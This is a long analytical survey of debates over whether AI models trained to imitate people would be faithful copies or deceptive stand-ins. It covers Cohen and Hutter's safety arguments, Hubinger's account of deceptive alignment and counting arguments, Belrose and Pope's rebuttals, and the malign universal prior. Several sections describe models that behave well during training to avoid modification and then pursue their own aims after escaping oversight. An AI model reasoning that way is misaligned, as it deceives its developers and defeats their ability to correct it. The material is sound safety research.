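One test of this used a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which would bring a request, it asked the agent for help 487 times on average. Clients would quit if the recommendations became clearly inconsistent with their tastes, but none did in any of 20 runs.

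The theorems cover any environment, including one in which mistakes are permanent. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model of the person always stays among those the imitator considers plausible. While it does, the imitator's behaviour converges to the person's, and the imitator asks for help less and less often. If the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the person in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge.

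These guarantees are too loose to be useful in practice. The limit on questions applies to the sum of the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking. If all the models of the travel agent start with equal weight, the limit is about 10^50, but the sum can't exceed 32,768, the number of steps in a run. The authors say they don't know whether better bounds are possible.

Cohen presented the result in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a post on an online forum, and Christiano replied with a case in which the imitator would have to ask constantly. Suppose N models are equally plausible and one of them is correct. On almost every decision, one wrong model gives a different answer from all the others, and it is a different model each time. On one decision, the correct model is the one that differs, and all the others give the same catastrophic answer. The imitator can't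 tell this decision from the rest, so it has to ask N times. The number of questions then grows as 1/w, and Christiano thought that w for a real person was probably below 2^(−10^14).

Cohen considered this case preposterous in the real world, because most wrong models would fail almost at once. He guessed that at least half the models with more weight than the truth would fail to predict the paragraph he was writing. While failures continue at that rate, each observation halves the number of remaining models, and the number of observations needed grows only with log(1/w). The wrong models that survive can imitate the person correctly but are disposed to depart from them at chosen moments.

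In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, proposed a rule for handling these survivors. Let ε be the largest total weight that the dangerous models could have at the start, and let δ be the smallest weight that the correct model could have. For a yes-or-no decision, the imitator answers if the remaining models all agree, or if the weight behind one answer exceeds the weight behind the other by more than ε. Otherwise it asks. The dangerous models don't have enough weight to determine the imitator's answer by themselves.

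Each question eliminates the models that got it wrong, which at first removes about half the remaining weight. Once the remaining weight is close to ε, each question removes at least one model with a weight of at least δ. This takes roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions in total, or about 1,000 if ε is one in a million and δ is one in a billion.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for people whose answers involve no randomness. But he gave significant probability to ε/δ being 2^100 or more, which would mean at least 10^30 questions. The argument for copies therefore requires that the target have a short description and that it not be too improbable compared with all the dangerous models taken together. Researchers disagree about how to count those models.

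### Six arguments that an imitator would be dangerous

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that dangerous models would be rare among imitators in particular. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation and easy to tell from a real person, and they expect advanced imitators to be good ones. This argument rules out only behaviour that no person has ever shown, so it is weaker than the claim that imitators will be faithful copies in every respect. They also rebut six arguments for the opposite conclusion.

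David Krueger's argument (2019) is the closest to simplicity bias. "Achieve X as well as possible" is often a shorter instruction than "achieve X as a person would", so an imitator might learn the shorter one, and the best way to guarantee almost any result is to control everything that could interfere with it. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model has to fit the whole dataset, and that one that behaves like a person in most situations but optimally in a few is more complicated than one that behaves like a person throughout. They add that people never take over the world just to be sure of achieving a goal, so even people's most careful work is easy to distinguish from optimal behaviour in this sense. The reply is convincing where the data show the difference, but it doesn't cover the rare exceptions that a training set leaves out, which the seven-input networks tended to smooth over.

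Gwern Branwen (2022) suggested that a model trained on human text might infer that its recent outputs belong to a story about a superintelligent AI, and continue the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that the model would continue the story as a human author would. Human authors can describe a fictional takeover, but they can't write a plan that would work in the real world.

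Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a model able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan, and could use that ability for its own ends. Cohen and Hutter point out that a planning routine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a description of their effects, and returns a plan. If the plan is to manufacture computers by sending emails, nothing happens until something sends them. An imitator uses the routine to predict which plan a person would make, and Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason why any part of the imitator would carry out that plan. If developers connect the imitator's outputs to an email account, its safety depends on whether those outputs are what the person would have chosen.

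Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that part of a predictive model might try to seize resources. Good prediction involves choosing what to think about, and the part of the model that makes these choices, which Cohen and Hutter call a subagent, would have the goal of predicting accurately. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subagent needs some account of what its actions do, and that two accounts would fit its entire past. In the simpler one, its choices affect only the calculation that leads to the next prediction. In the more complicated one, they also affect a physical computer on Earth and, through it, the outside world. Because engineers build computers to prevent such side effects, the subagent would never have observed any. A subagent that uses the simpler account has no reason to try to affect the outside world.

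They anticipate the objection that a model good enough to predict people already understands the Earth, including the computer it runs on. They answer that this understanding covers only the actions the subagent actually takes. To choose between actions, the subagent also needs to know what would happen if it took the others, and the rules that connect those hypothetical actions to the Earth add complexity.

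In 2016, Christiano argued that if a predictor considers a very wide range of possible worlds, some of them might contain intelligent beings who guess that someone is using their world to make predictions. These beings could broadcast data that match ours and, once the predictor relies on those data, insert mistakes that serve their interests. Christiano thinks this argument could apply to the AI systems people end up building, but doesn't consider that likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to choose our world from some range of important and exploitable worlds, and that a model drawing from that range directly, without any beings, would make the same predictions and be simpler.

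They also reject Christiano's suggestion that the beings help explain which part of the world the data come from. They argue that specifying the location takes the same number of bits whether or not beings choose it. Kosoy had sided with Christiano on this point in the 2021 discussion. She wrote that a hypothesis that includes such beings could greatly shorten the description of the location, because it would explain why the predictor is at a point worth attacking.

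The last argument is deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and co-authors described in 2019. In this scenario, a subagent with its own aims imitates people during training so that training will not change it, then pursues those aims once developers deploy the model. Cohen and Hutter object that the original examples concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, rather than imitation. They give two reasons why the scenario is unlikely for an imitator.

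Their first reason is that the subagent needs beliefs that are useless for predicting people. It has to believe that the world continues after the next change to its weights, that its outputs affect that world, and that a later version of the network is still itself. An imitator receives a situation and outputs probabilities for what a person would do next. It never observes the effects of its outputs, so these beliefs would make the subagent's description longer without improving its predictions.

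The other reason is that the subagent could not protect its own weights. Some part of the network must calculate what a person would do, or the model would fail in training. During training, the subagent's only useful contribution is to approve that part's answer, and a constant "yes" would work equally well. Training should therefore replace the subagent with something simpler or put its weights to better use. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to recognise the artist in audio files and the subject in pictures, then trains on pictures alone. Its ability to recognise artists would fade.

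They hedge this reason more than the others because it depends on how the network is built. If the subagent shares weights with the part that imitates, the argument becomes more complicated, though they think a more careful version still works. The argument also assumes that the imitating part would be just as accurate without the subagent. If the model relies on the subagent's reasoning to work out the person's answer, removing the subagent would make the predictions worse, so training would preserve it.

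### The best possible result of imitative amplification

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) agree that imitation would have many of the safety benefits of their own proposal, which uses models to predict what people would write under specified conditions. But they see no reason to think a model trained purely by imitation would become more capable than the people it imitates. Iterated amplification is an attempt to get past this limit.

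Hubinger argues that the version of the scheme that trains purely by imitation has a best possible result that people can reason about. Write A(M) for the answers of a person who can consult model M. Training pushes M to match A(M), and if it succeeds perfectly on every question, then

M = A(M) = A(A(M)) = A(A(A(M))) = ...

Unrolled in this way, the model is HCH. Hubinger contrasts this with training a model to win a person's approval, where nobody knows what a perfect score would produce and the model could learn to manipulate the person. Real training falls short of HCH, so he claims only that if the best possible result is safe, pushing harder towards it is less likely to make the model worse.

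If the chain of consultations never ends, the equation M = A(M) can have solutions other than HCH. For example, if the person repeats the model's answers, every possible model satisfies the equation, so perfect training would not single out HCH. The argument works when each person either answers directly or asks questions that the people further down can eventually settle.

Even when the chain does end, a perfect score determines only the outputs. For any model that gives the same answers as HCH, another could give those answers and also interfere with the computer's operating system while it calculates them. A loss computed only from answers is the same for both. The optimum argument therefore supports only the conclusion that the model agrees with HCH on every input, and researchers need a further argument, such as simplicity, to conclude that the model shares the person's aims. It is also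 uncertain whether HCH itself would be safe. Human society also consists of people, and it often does things that no individual in it would choose.

### When no copy fits in the network

All these arguments assume that the target is realizable, which in the Bayesian bound means that it has some positive weight w. If no available model matches the target, w is zero, log2(1/w) is infinite, and the bound says nothing. The best remaining option is to compare the predictor with the closest available model, μ′, which has weight w′:

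extra loss ≤ log2(1/w′) + [−log2 μ′(x) + log2 μ(x)]

The term in brackets is the closest model's shortfall, and it grows with every prediction. If that model loses an average of 0.01 bit per prediction, the shortfall over 10^12 predictions is 10^10 bits, ten times the one-off loss in the earlier illustration. More data no longer makes the average extra loss go to zero.

Cohen says in the forum post that an imitator can be bigger than the person it models. This is true in principle, but developers want models that are cheap to run, and a network big enough to model one person might still be too small to model the 11,111 people in the five-level tree. In the paper, Cohen and colleagues concede that a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. They suggest that if the closest available model rarely causes a certain kind of disaster, the imitator will rarely cause it either,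 but they don't prove this.

Yudkowsky's criticism of amplification, as a reader named Eli summarised it in his notes, turns the objection into a dilemma. Exact imitations of people would need enormous computing power, and only a system that was already very superintelligent could produce them. Inexact imitations might lose the intelligence that made people worth imitating.

Christiano responds that imitation can be good enough to be useful without being exact. He considers it fairly plausible, but not obvious, that too much of human thinking is hidden for a model to learn it by imitation. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he takes five years of progress in language modelling as significant evidence for imitation. He puts the chance that training AI to imitate human thought will be economically competitive when AI transforms the economy at about 50 per cent. He also mentions methods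 between copying each step of someone's reasoning and training only on final results. His response answers the worry about usefulness but gives up the exact copy on which the Bayesian guarantee depends.

Kosoy has tried to extend the theory to this situation. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, she explains that she and her collaborators developed a theory called infra-Bayesianism for learners that cannot assume the true environment is among their models. In the forum discussion, she described models that cover only the parts of reality that the available computing power can handle. Christiano was fairly uncertain whether this approach would work for imitation.

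Larger networks would weaken the objection but not remove it. Once a network is big enough to hold a model of a brain, the copy has some positive weight, but that weight is tiny because a brain takes so many bits to describe. Evolution, upbringing and culture also explain many features of human brains, so a system that understood those causes could predict much of a person's behaviour without storing a full description of the brain. Such a system might be an agent that reasons about people, and its description could be shorter than the copy's.

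Defenders of this view have two replies. The first is that models trained to predict text seem to learn to plan by imitating people who plan, since it is much easier to prompt them to imitate a human planner than to find a prediction problem that forces them to plan for themselves. This evidence comes from models that are far from simulating a brain, so it may not carry over to much larger ones. The second reply is that a network can do only a fixed amount of computation for each answer, and working out a person's habits from their causes takes far more of it than storing the habits directly. But simulating a brain also takes a great deal of computation, so a model that could run a faithful copy could probably do the extra reasoning too.

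## The view that the simplest imitator is a stand-in with its own aims

People who expect training to produce something simpler than a faithful copy may mean that the imitator will leave out some of the target's behaviour, or that it will have aims of its own. Either can happen without the other. The networks that smoothed over an exception in a seven-input table lost detail but had no aims, while a human impostor may have his own aims and still know every habit of the person he impersonates. A preference for short computations therefore doesn't show that an imitator will have aims of its own. That conclusion also requires that the short computation pursues a goal, and that the goal is unlikely to be the target's.

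### Two worries about copying Bob

In an online discussion of one of Hubinger's proposals, a reader named Edouard explained the appeal of imitation with an imaginary man called Bob, who is clever and wants the best for humanity. If engineers could copy Bob's brain into software and run it a million times faster, he could do a million years of thinking in a single year to plan for the arrival of very powerful AI. Nobody can copy a brain, but developers could train a model to respond as Bob does and speed that up instead. The model should be as trustworthy as Bob, unless training introduces a danger of its own.

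Yudkowsky answered that the imitation Bobs would be imperfect and would kill people if they did vast amounts of work. Edouard asked whether he meant that this would happen even if the copying errors were random, and Yudkowsky said that was closer to his point. His objection therefore requires only that copying Bob loses some detail.

Hubinger agreed that it would be unsafe to amplify such a model, but his concern was the model's aims. He wrote that a model known only to behave like Bob probably doesn't care about imitating Bob. More likely, it has an objective of its own that happens to produce similar behaviour. This worry would remain even if the model reproduced every answer Bob gave in the training data.

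Hubinger wanted developers to look for a model that really was trying to imitate Bob, or rather Bob with many copies of himself to consult. Even that aim could be dangerous, because a model might seize more computers to imitate Bob more accurately. He therefore proposed an objective that concerns only the model's own outputs and not the state of the world, so the model would gain nothing by acquiring computers. He claimed that such models are not very complicated, but accepted that developers would have to do a lot of work to make sure training produced one.

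### Three reasons for giving the right answers

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the edited transcript of a talk, Hubinger explains why he expects training to produce the wrong aims. He assumes that training is so varied that a model can succeed only by fully understanding what its developers want. In one experiment, an agent was trained to collect a coin in a game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen, and it learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Developers can correct this by moving the coin, and Hubinger imagines them making such corrections until the model behaves perfectly in every situation they can create.

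In his account, three kinds of model could pass this training. The last column of the table applies his scheme to an imitator.

| Hubinger's name | Why the model does well in training | What its goal has to specify | Example in an imitator of Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | It has exactly the goal that the developers want | Everything the developers want | Bob's own values and habits |
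| Corrigibly aligned | It wants to do whatever the developers want, and uses its knowledge of the world to find out what that is | Where to look for what the developers want | Answer as Bob would |
| Deceptively aligned | It has an unrelated long-term goal, and works out that doing well in training will let it pursue that goal later | Any one lasting aim | Make as many paperclips as possible |

He illustrates the difference with an analogy from the researcher Buck Shlegeris, in which God looks for people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he shares God's values. Martin Luther follows it because he is determined to study the Bible and do what it says. Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued that believing in God is a good bet, follows it because he is afraid of going to hell. God could not tell them apart by watching how well they follow the Bible.

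Hubinger distinguishes deceptive alignment from ordinary dishonesty. A language model may reproduce a programming mistake that is common in its training data, even if it can write the correct code. An imitator of Bob that repeated his mistakes would be imitating him correctly, but a deceptively aligned imitator would give Bob's answers only because this served some other purpose.

Hubinger compares the lengths of these models by dividing each into knowledge of the world, a procedure for planning, and a goal. All of them need the same knowledge and much the same planning, so they differ mainly in the length of the goal. A built-in goal gets longer as the developers' wishes become more complicated. A pointer to the developers' wishes can be shorter, but it has to pick out exactly the right thing. For example, a duckling can find its mother with the very short rule of following the first thing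 it sees, but the rule fails if it sees a human first.

The description of an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips, stays the same length however complicated the task is. Hubinger concludes that the deceptive model is the simplest for any sufficiently complicated task. He concedes that this model has to reason more before each answer, which is a disadvantage if training also favours fast computations.

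### If the route through training matters

This comparison of lengths applies if training reliably ends at the simplest solution that fits. Hubinger leans slightly towards thinking it does, partly because of the Oxford group's comparison of SGD with random sampling. He reaches the same conclusion on the opposite assumption, that the result depends heavily on the route training takes.

On this account, a model first acquires rough goals, such as moving to the right. Its knowledge of the world also improves, which brings most of the early gains. Eventually, the model's understanding of what its developers want is more accurate than its rough goals. Gradient descent can close this gap in several ways, including correcting the goals little by little and building an accurate pointer to what the developers want, but these two take many small steps with diminishing returns.

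Hubinger thinks it would be quicker to extend one of the model's existing goals over a longer time. A model that wants coins in the current game becomes a model that wants coins indefinitely. If it understands training, it works out that it should do well for now, and it immediately uses everything it knows about what its developers want. After that, the content of the goal no longer affects the score, so training puts no pressure on the goal to change.

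In a comment on the talk, Robert Kirk doubted that stretching a goal over a longer time is so easy, because the model has to be able to plan far ahead and some goals depend on a particular moment, such as starting to finish a task when time is nearly up. He also doubted that a gap would open between a model's goals and its knowledge. Both probably use the same internal concepts, so the goals would improve as the concepts did.

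Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, raises a difficulty for the idea that deception could arise during pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. A model has reason to deceive only if it cares more about what it can achieve after escaping human oversight than about everything it can achieve before. A model that understood its situation would expect much more pre-training, followed by more training under close supervision. A slightly longer-term goal would therefore give it no reason to deceive, so lengthening the goal would give gradient descent no reward signal until the goal was very long-term.

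### How well the argument fits imitation

Hubinger's comparison depends on the developers wanting something complicated. He says that if the objective is very simple, perhaps just predicting the world, a model could quite easily learn it perfectly. For this reason he guessed in 2022 that pre-training would not make language models deceptive, though he was not very confident.

In the comments he roughly estimated an 80 per cent chance of deceptively aligned models if reinforcement learning in complex environments is the first route to AI that transforms the world, and a 30 per cent chance if language modelling is. For language models that developers keep enlarging without limit, his estimate was about 70 per cent. The figures for language models count only cases in which the model itself is deceptive, not those in which it plays a deceptive character in a text.

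Bob is complicated, but the goal of imitating him can be simple. In Hubinger's scheme, the description of Bob belongs to the model's knowledge, which every successful imitator needs, so the goal only has to be "answer as Bob would". Kirk made a similar, more general argument. A deceptive model has to know what its developers want, and its planning procedure has to be able to refer to that knowledge to act on it for now. If a short reference is available to the deceptive model, an honest model can use the same reference as its goal, which would then be about as short as "make paperclips".

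One possible answer from the talk is that an imitator could aim at many things, such as what Bob thinks, what he says, what he types or what the computer records. Choosing the wrong one would make it less accurate whenever these differ. A deceptive model does not need the choice fixed in its weights, because it can work out in each situation what training rewards.

Another reader pointed out that a model could instead have the goal of finding out what training rewards and doing that. Such a model would be just as flexible without being deceptive. The same reader thought a model was unlikely to acquire this goal early in training, so the issue again depends on the path training takes. Such a model would not be a faithful copy of Bob either, because it would give the recorded answers if they ever differed from Bob's.

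These replies remove most of the difference in length that Hubinger's argument depends on for imitation. They do not show that a deceptive imitator is unlikely, because the number of possible goals may matter as well as their length. Suppose the goal of answering as Bob would and 1,000 unrelated long-term goals each take 20 bits to write. With a bias of 2^−K, all of these goals are equally probable, so getting one of the unrelated goals is 1,000 times as likely as getting the one about Bob.

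### Whether deceptive models outnumber honest ones

Writers on this subject often call deceptively aligned models schemers. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* argues that a random model that does well in training is likely to be a schemer, because there are more possible schemers than alternatives. By analogy, many people could have Pascal's reason for following the Bible, few could have Luther's, and only one could have that of Jesus. On this argument, anyone who expects a different outcome has to show that SGD systematically favours the alternatives. Joe Carlsmith found a looser version of this counting argument more convincing.

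Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), a post for the blog AI Optimists. They pointed out that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks will fail to generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers, if leading zeros count, and 19,999 possible sums. About 10^430,096,561 functions fit the 992 examples, and the share of these that get even half of the other sums right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to calculate. If more numerous solutions were more likely, the network would almost certainly have failed on new sums, but such networks do generalise.

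Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should have equal probabilities unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The results depend on how the possibilities are divided. If the two possibilities are that an event happens or that it doesn't, every event has a probability of one half. If every orientation of a die is equally likely, the die should often land balanced on a corner. They conclude that the number of goals that would make a model scheme is no evidence of how often training produces a scheming model. They put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

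This figure is much stronger than their criticism justifies, because showing that an argument for schemers fails gives no reason to rule schemers out. They also cite evidence about the biases of neural networks, but they only sketch it in the post.

Hubinger agreed that counting functions is a mistake and said he had never meant to do so. He said the right approach is to count algorithms, the procedures that compute the functions. His example was a set of points that lie on a straight line. There are endless ways to learn the line, because a short program that computes it can contain any amount of extra material that has no effect, such as programmers' comments, and each variation counts as another program. It is therefore a mistake to assume that there is only one way to learn the line, and to conclude that memorising should be more common because there are endless ways to memorise the points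 and do anything at all elsewhere.

Another participant made the same point with a network that can hold the equivalent of a one-megabyte program, or 8 million bits. Suppose a table of the training examples fills half of this space. The other 4 million bits can take any values, so about 2^4,000,000 programs contain the table. If a rule that explains the examples takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, it leaves 7,992,000 bits free, and about 2^7,992,000 programs contain it. By this count, programs that follow the rule far outnumber those that memorise. Buzaglo and colleagues counted free weights in much the same way when they proved that random networks can generalise.

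If the space is unlimited, a program of L bits fixes only the first L bits, so a random string begins with that program with probability 2^−L. Weighting every program this way gives the universal prior. Belrose objected that this is not indifference, because it strongly favors short programs. Hubinger replied that this preference follows from treating every bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1. This part of the dispute is mostly about words, since both accept that a program's weight halves with each extra bit.

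Belrose and Pope also tried to show that appeals to simplicity lead to absurd results. They wrote that a network that overfits could compute something trivial on new inputs, such as a constant, so it should be simpler than one that generalises. This parody is weaker than the one about counting functions, because a program that gives a constant answer on new inputs must still store either the training examples or both the rule and a way to detect when not to apply it. Either would usually take more bits than the rule alone.

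Carlsmith argued that the same objection does not apply to schemers, although they also change their behaviour at some point. On his view, a schemer pursues the same goal all along and needs no stored instruction to change course, because it can work out from its circumstances when imitation has stopped being useful.

### Whether a network has one algorithm to count

Belrose then questioned what Hubinger meant by an algorithm. Belrose disagreed if Hubinger meant that there is an objective fact about which program or circuit a trained network carries out, and that one should count these programs. A network's weights compute a function, but people may be able to describe the steps in between in several ways, with no fact about which description is right.

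Belrose and Pope take a similar view of goals. They argue that a model learns many habits that different circumstances trigger, and that people sometimes find it convenient to summarise these habits as a goal. They describe a hospital system that asks a language model for several surgical plans, then picks the one that a second program rates as least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The system has an explicit objective, but given enough plans to choose from, it would eventually pick ones that exploit flaws in the ratings, such as having the staff clean the operating room over and over without ever operating, instead of continuing to get better at avoiding lawsuits. Belrose and Pope therefore doubt that searching for high scores on an internal objective would lead to the flexible plotting that scheming requires.

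The example shows that an objective inside a system need not describe what the system does, but it shows less about a system that plans well enough to imitate a clever person. Bob can form a goal, remember it and invent new ways to reach it, and a good imitator of Bob has to reproduce at least the results of that ability. We can't tell from the hospital system whether an imitator with that ability would use it for a goal of its own.

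Belrose and Pope are right that counting functions is a poor guide to what training finds, and Hubinger accepts this. Their comparison with overfitting does not refute a count that gives more weight to shorter programs, because such a count correctly predicts that networks will often generalise. But generalising well does not distinguish a faithful copy from a schemer, since a schemer also gives Bob's answers to new questions until it has a reason to stop. Hubinger still has to show that unrelated long-term goals have more total weight than goals that refer to Bob. His reasons for thinking so are informal, and they are weakest for models trained to imitate.

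Belrose's doubts about algorithms make it hard to count networks by their aims, but researchers could still count them by their behaviour. They could ask how much of weight space consists of networks that reproduce Bob's answers in training but depart drastically from them on some other inputs. This is a question about the posterior over functions, and answering it would not require deciding what aims any network has. The answer would not explain why a network departed from Bob, but the departure itself may be what matters to someone who relies on the imitator.

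The two sides nearly agreed on this approach. Belrose suggested basing the count on the Gaussian process that describes very wide networks, the approximation that the Oxford group used. Hubinger replied that this was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, but added that it would be hard to connect such low-level properties of a network to something like deception. Belrose had never seen anyone make such an argument. Even a successful calculation would describe random sampling, so it would apply to a real imitator only to the extent that SGD's choices resemble random ones.

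### The malign universal prior

Belrose also claimed that Hubinger's reasoning was a repackaged version of an older argument by Christiano about the universal prior. Bayesian prediction with this prior is called Solomonoff induction, and it seems to be the ideal form of simplicity bias. Christiano argued that it might be malign, meaning that agents with aims of their own could control its predictions.

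These agents are the beings whom Cohen and Hutter tried to rule out. They supply matching data until the predictor relies on them, then insert mistakes. A preference for short programs could favour them because a short program can simulate an entire universe. The laws of physics and the starting conditions may take few bits to write down, even if the universe becomes very complicated as it develops. If the beings put their data somewhere easy to locate, a program that simulates their universe and reads out the data fits everything the predictor has seen, and it may be shorter than a program that describes the real source directly.

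Suppose the data are Bob's answers, and the program containing the beings is 30 bits shorter than the shortest direct description of Bob. The program with the beings then starts with about a billion times as much weight as the direct description, and keeps this advantage as long as the beings continue to give Bob's answers. The deception comes from the beings, even though nobody designed the program to deceive anyone. The program is short because it describes only the conditions that gave rise to the beings.

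Cohen and Hutter dispute that the beings would make the program shorter. John Wentworth raised another objection in a comment on a later account of the argument. He pointed out that Solomonoff induction eventually predicts as well as any computable method, in any computable world. Each mistake the beings insert reduces their weight in the prediction, so if they keep inserting mistakes, they should lose all their influence given enough data. But no one can calculate how much data is enough, and the beings could predict perfectly for a very long time and then insert one mistake when it matters.

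### Why the argument may not apply to networks

Computation is the main obstacle to applying Christiano's argument to neural networks. The universal prior does not depend on how long a program runs, so a short program that simulates billions of years of history gets the same weight as one of equal length that finishes at once. A network performs a limited number of calculations for each answer, so it could not simulate the evolution of intelligent life from scratch. The programs that make the universal prior malign are therefore not among the functions it can compute. Belrose and Pope also stress that nobody could build a predictor that uses the universal prior, because a computer cannot run every program to the end or tell which ones will stop.

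The bias of a network also differs from a preference for short programs. For example, wide random networks almost never compute the parity function, although a very short program can. A schemer could therefore have a short description and still be rare among the networks that fit the training data.

Christiano's argument and Hubinger's also differ in where the agent comes from. In Christiano's, it comes from life that evolves inside a complete simulation of a universe. Another participant in the counting dispute called this case extremely speculative and noted that arguments about trained models never rely on it. Hubinger denied that his criticism of the post depended on Solomonoff induction in particular, and said that a similar count works for a prior over circuits. In his account, the agent is the network itself, which has learned to plan because planning helps it do well in training.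 That requires far less computation than simulating a universe, so the limits on a network's computation are a weaker objection to Hubinger's argument than to Christiano's.

The difference between networks and the universal prior also came up in the discussion under Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), an essay against halting AI research. One participant saw no reason to think that the bias of neural networks is malign, and called a preference for simplicity good news for alignment. Another disagreed, saying that "essentially all of my hope for neural net inductive biases" came from their being unlike a true simplicity prior. The first replied that they did not mean simplicity in the sense of Solomonoff's method, and that they would be shocked if the bias of networks had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity.

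That last remark is too strong, because the Oxford group found that the frequencies of their small networks' functions did follow a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. But they measured strings of 128 bits, which are far too short to reveal whether a network favours computations that contain an agent. As networks grow, there may also be less reason to hope that they differ from a true simplicity prior. In his talk, Hubinger argues that larger networks do better because they can use simpler algorithms that take more computation, and he predicts that developers will move towards them as they look for models that generalise better. A larger network still could not simulate a universe, but it would have more room for the extra reasoning that a deceptive imitator has to do before each answer.

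## Which measure of simplicity counts, and how large the gap is

People who expect training to produce a faithful copy and people who expect a stand-in agree that training favours simple models, but they measure simplicity differently. The first group compares the lengths of whole descriptions of the data, while the second mostly compares the lengths of goals. Either comparison predicts what training will produce only if networks favour simplicity by that measure and the difference in length is large enough to outweigh the evidence in the training data.

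### The choice of language

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for a task can describe that task in a few bits, while another language may need a long program for it. The invariance theorem limits the difference. For any two languages A and B, someone can write an interpreter, a program in A that reads programs written in B and carries them out. Therefore

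K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where c is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. An interpreter in the other direction gives the reverse limit. This is why writers often treat K as a property of the object itself. If the shortest description of a person takes a billion bits, an interpreter of 1,000 bits hardly changes it.

A comparison between two models is much more sensitive to the choice of language. Suppose that in language A a stand-in is 20 bits shorter than a faithful copy, and that each interpreter takes 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text. Moving to language B can lengthen or shorten each description by up to 1,000 bits. The gap in B could be anything from 2,020 bits in the stand-in's favour to 1,980 bits in the copy's favour, so the theorem does not settle which model is simpler.

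*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that the mathematical guarantee applies when someone fixes two languages and then considers longer and longer sequences. The difference in complexity per symbol between the two languages then shrinks to zero. But if someone starts with one particular sequence, they can choose two languages that give it arbitrarily different complexities. The dispute about imitators starts with particular models, so the guarantee does not help.

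Carlsmith calls the view that simplicity is objective, and that the various measures all track it imperfectly, "simplicity realism". He accepts that different measures often lead to similar conclusions, but he does not want to assume the view. The measures that Valle Pérez and colleagues tried on tables of 128 rows broadly agreed. However, it is much easier for measures to agree on which tables are roughly simple than on a length to within 20 bits.

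### What the word "simplicity" explains

The Oxford group compared their networks to Solomonoff induction because both keep every hypothesis but strongly prefer simpler ones. Sterkenburg doubts that this comparison means much. Any probability distribution corresponds to a code that gives probable outcomes short codewords, so every predictor prefers whatever is short in its own code. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can also choose a language and a limit on computing time that make it an approximation of Solomonoff's method.

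He finds it interesting that the networks' prior resembles one popular compression algorithm and that this suits real data, but he sees this as the start of an explanation. The remaining work is to find out which kinds of data the bias suits.

He also questions whether Solomonoff's method supports Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations deserve preference. The method is reliable because it gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very large set, which is also why a Bayesian predictor's losses are bounded. The proof of reliability works however the weights are divided, as long as none is zero, so it doesn't require a preference for short programs.

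Carlsmith warns of a related confusion he calls "trivial simplicity", in which people call a hypothesis simple merely because it is probable. Suppose a murderer is equally likely to be any of a thousand people in a town. "The murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", and some would call it simpler for that reason. Carlsmith suspects that people who call schemers' goals simple sometimes mean only that there are many such goals, which restates the counting argument.

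He has a similar suspicion about the theoretical bound on the probability of complex functions. If the codewords come from the distribution over weights, probable functions have short codes by construction. He acknowledges that this objection doesn't apply to the sampling experiments, because Lempel-Ziv complexity is defined without reference to the network. Those experiments could have found no bias towards simple outputs, and Dingle and colleagues found none for the random matrix they tested.

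*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (2026) extends the criticism to most current explanations of why networks predict well. The paper, by Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, starts from the classical theory of learning, which links good prediction to the size of the class of models a learner can choose from. A small class cannot fit arbitrary data, so a member that fits the training examples will probably fit new ones too. This holds even if every model in the class is complicated.

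Neural networks can fit random labels, so the class of functions they can represent isn't small. More recent explanations are therefore based on the idea that training selects the simplest individual model that fits the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking the simplicity of individual models to good prediction. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle.

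One of their examples is the family of curves sin(αx), which has a single adjustable number but an unlimited ability to fit labels. They accept that some guarantees, such as certain PAC-Bayes bounds, apply to individual models, but point out that these are tight only when the problem suits the prior. Buzaglo and colleagues' guarantee also has this form, because the number of examples it requires depends on how often random weights compute the target.

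For models trained to imitate, this criticism undermines only the idea that a bias that works for photographs must also work for imitating people. It leaves open whether networks have a bias towards one kind of imitator.

### Small weights and short programs

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that the bias of neural networks is related to Kolmogorov complexity under certain conditions. One participant in the discussion under Belrose's essay against halting AI research had doubted that the two have anything to do with each other. The connection comes from weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. This keeps down the weight norm, which here means the sum of the sizes of all the weights, each raised to a fixed power p.

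The theorem covers looped transformers, language-model-like networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and can extend their working memory without limit, so they can carry out any program. Every weight must be a multiple of a fixed step δ. The smallest weight norm that lets such a network compute a function f then satisfies

min ‖θ‖^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log2 K(f)

where ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

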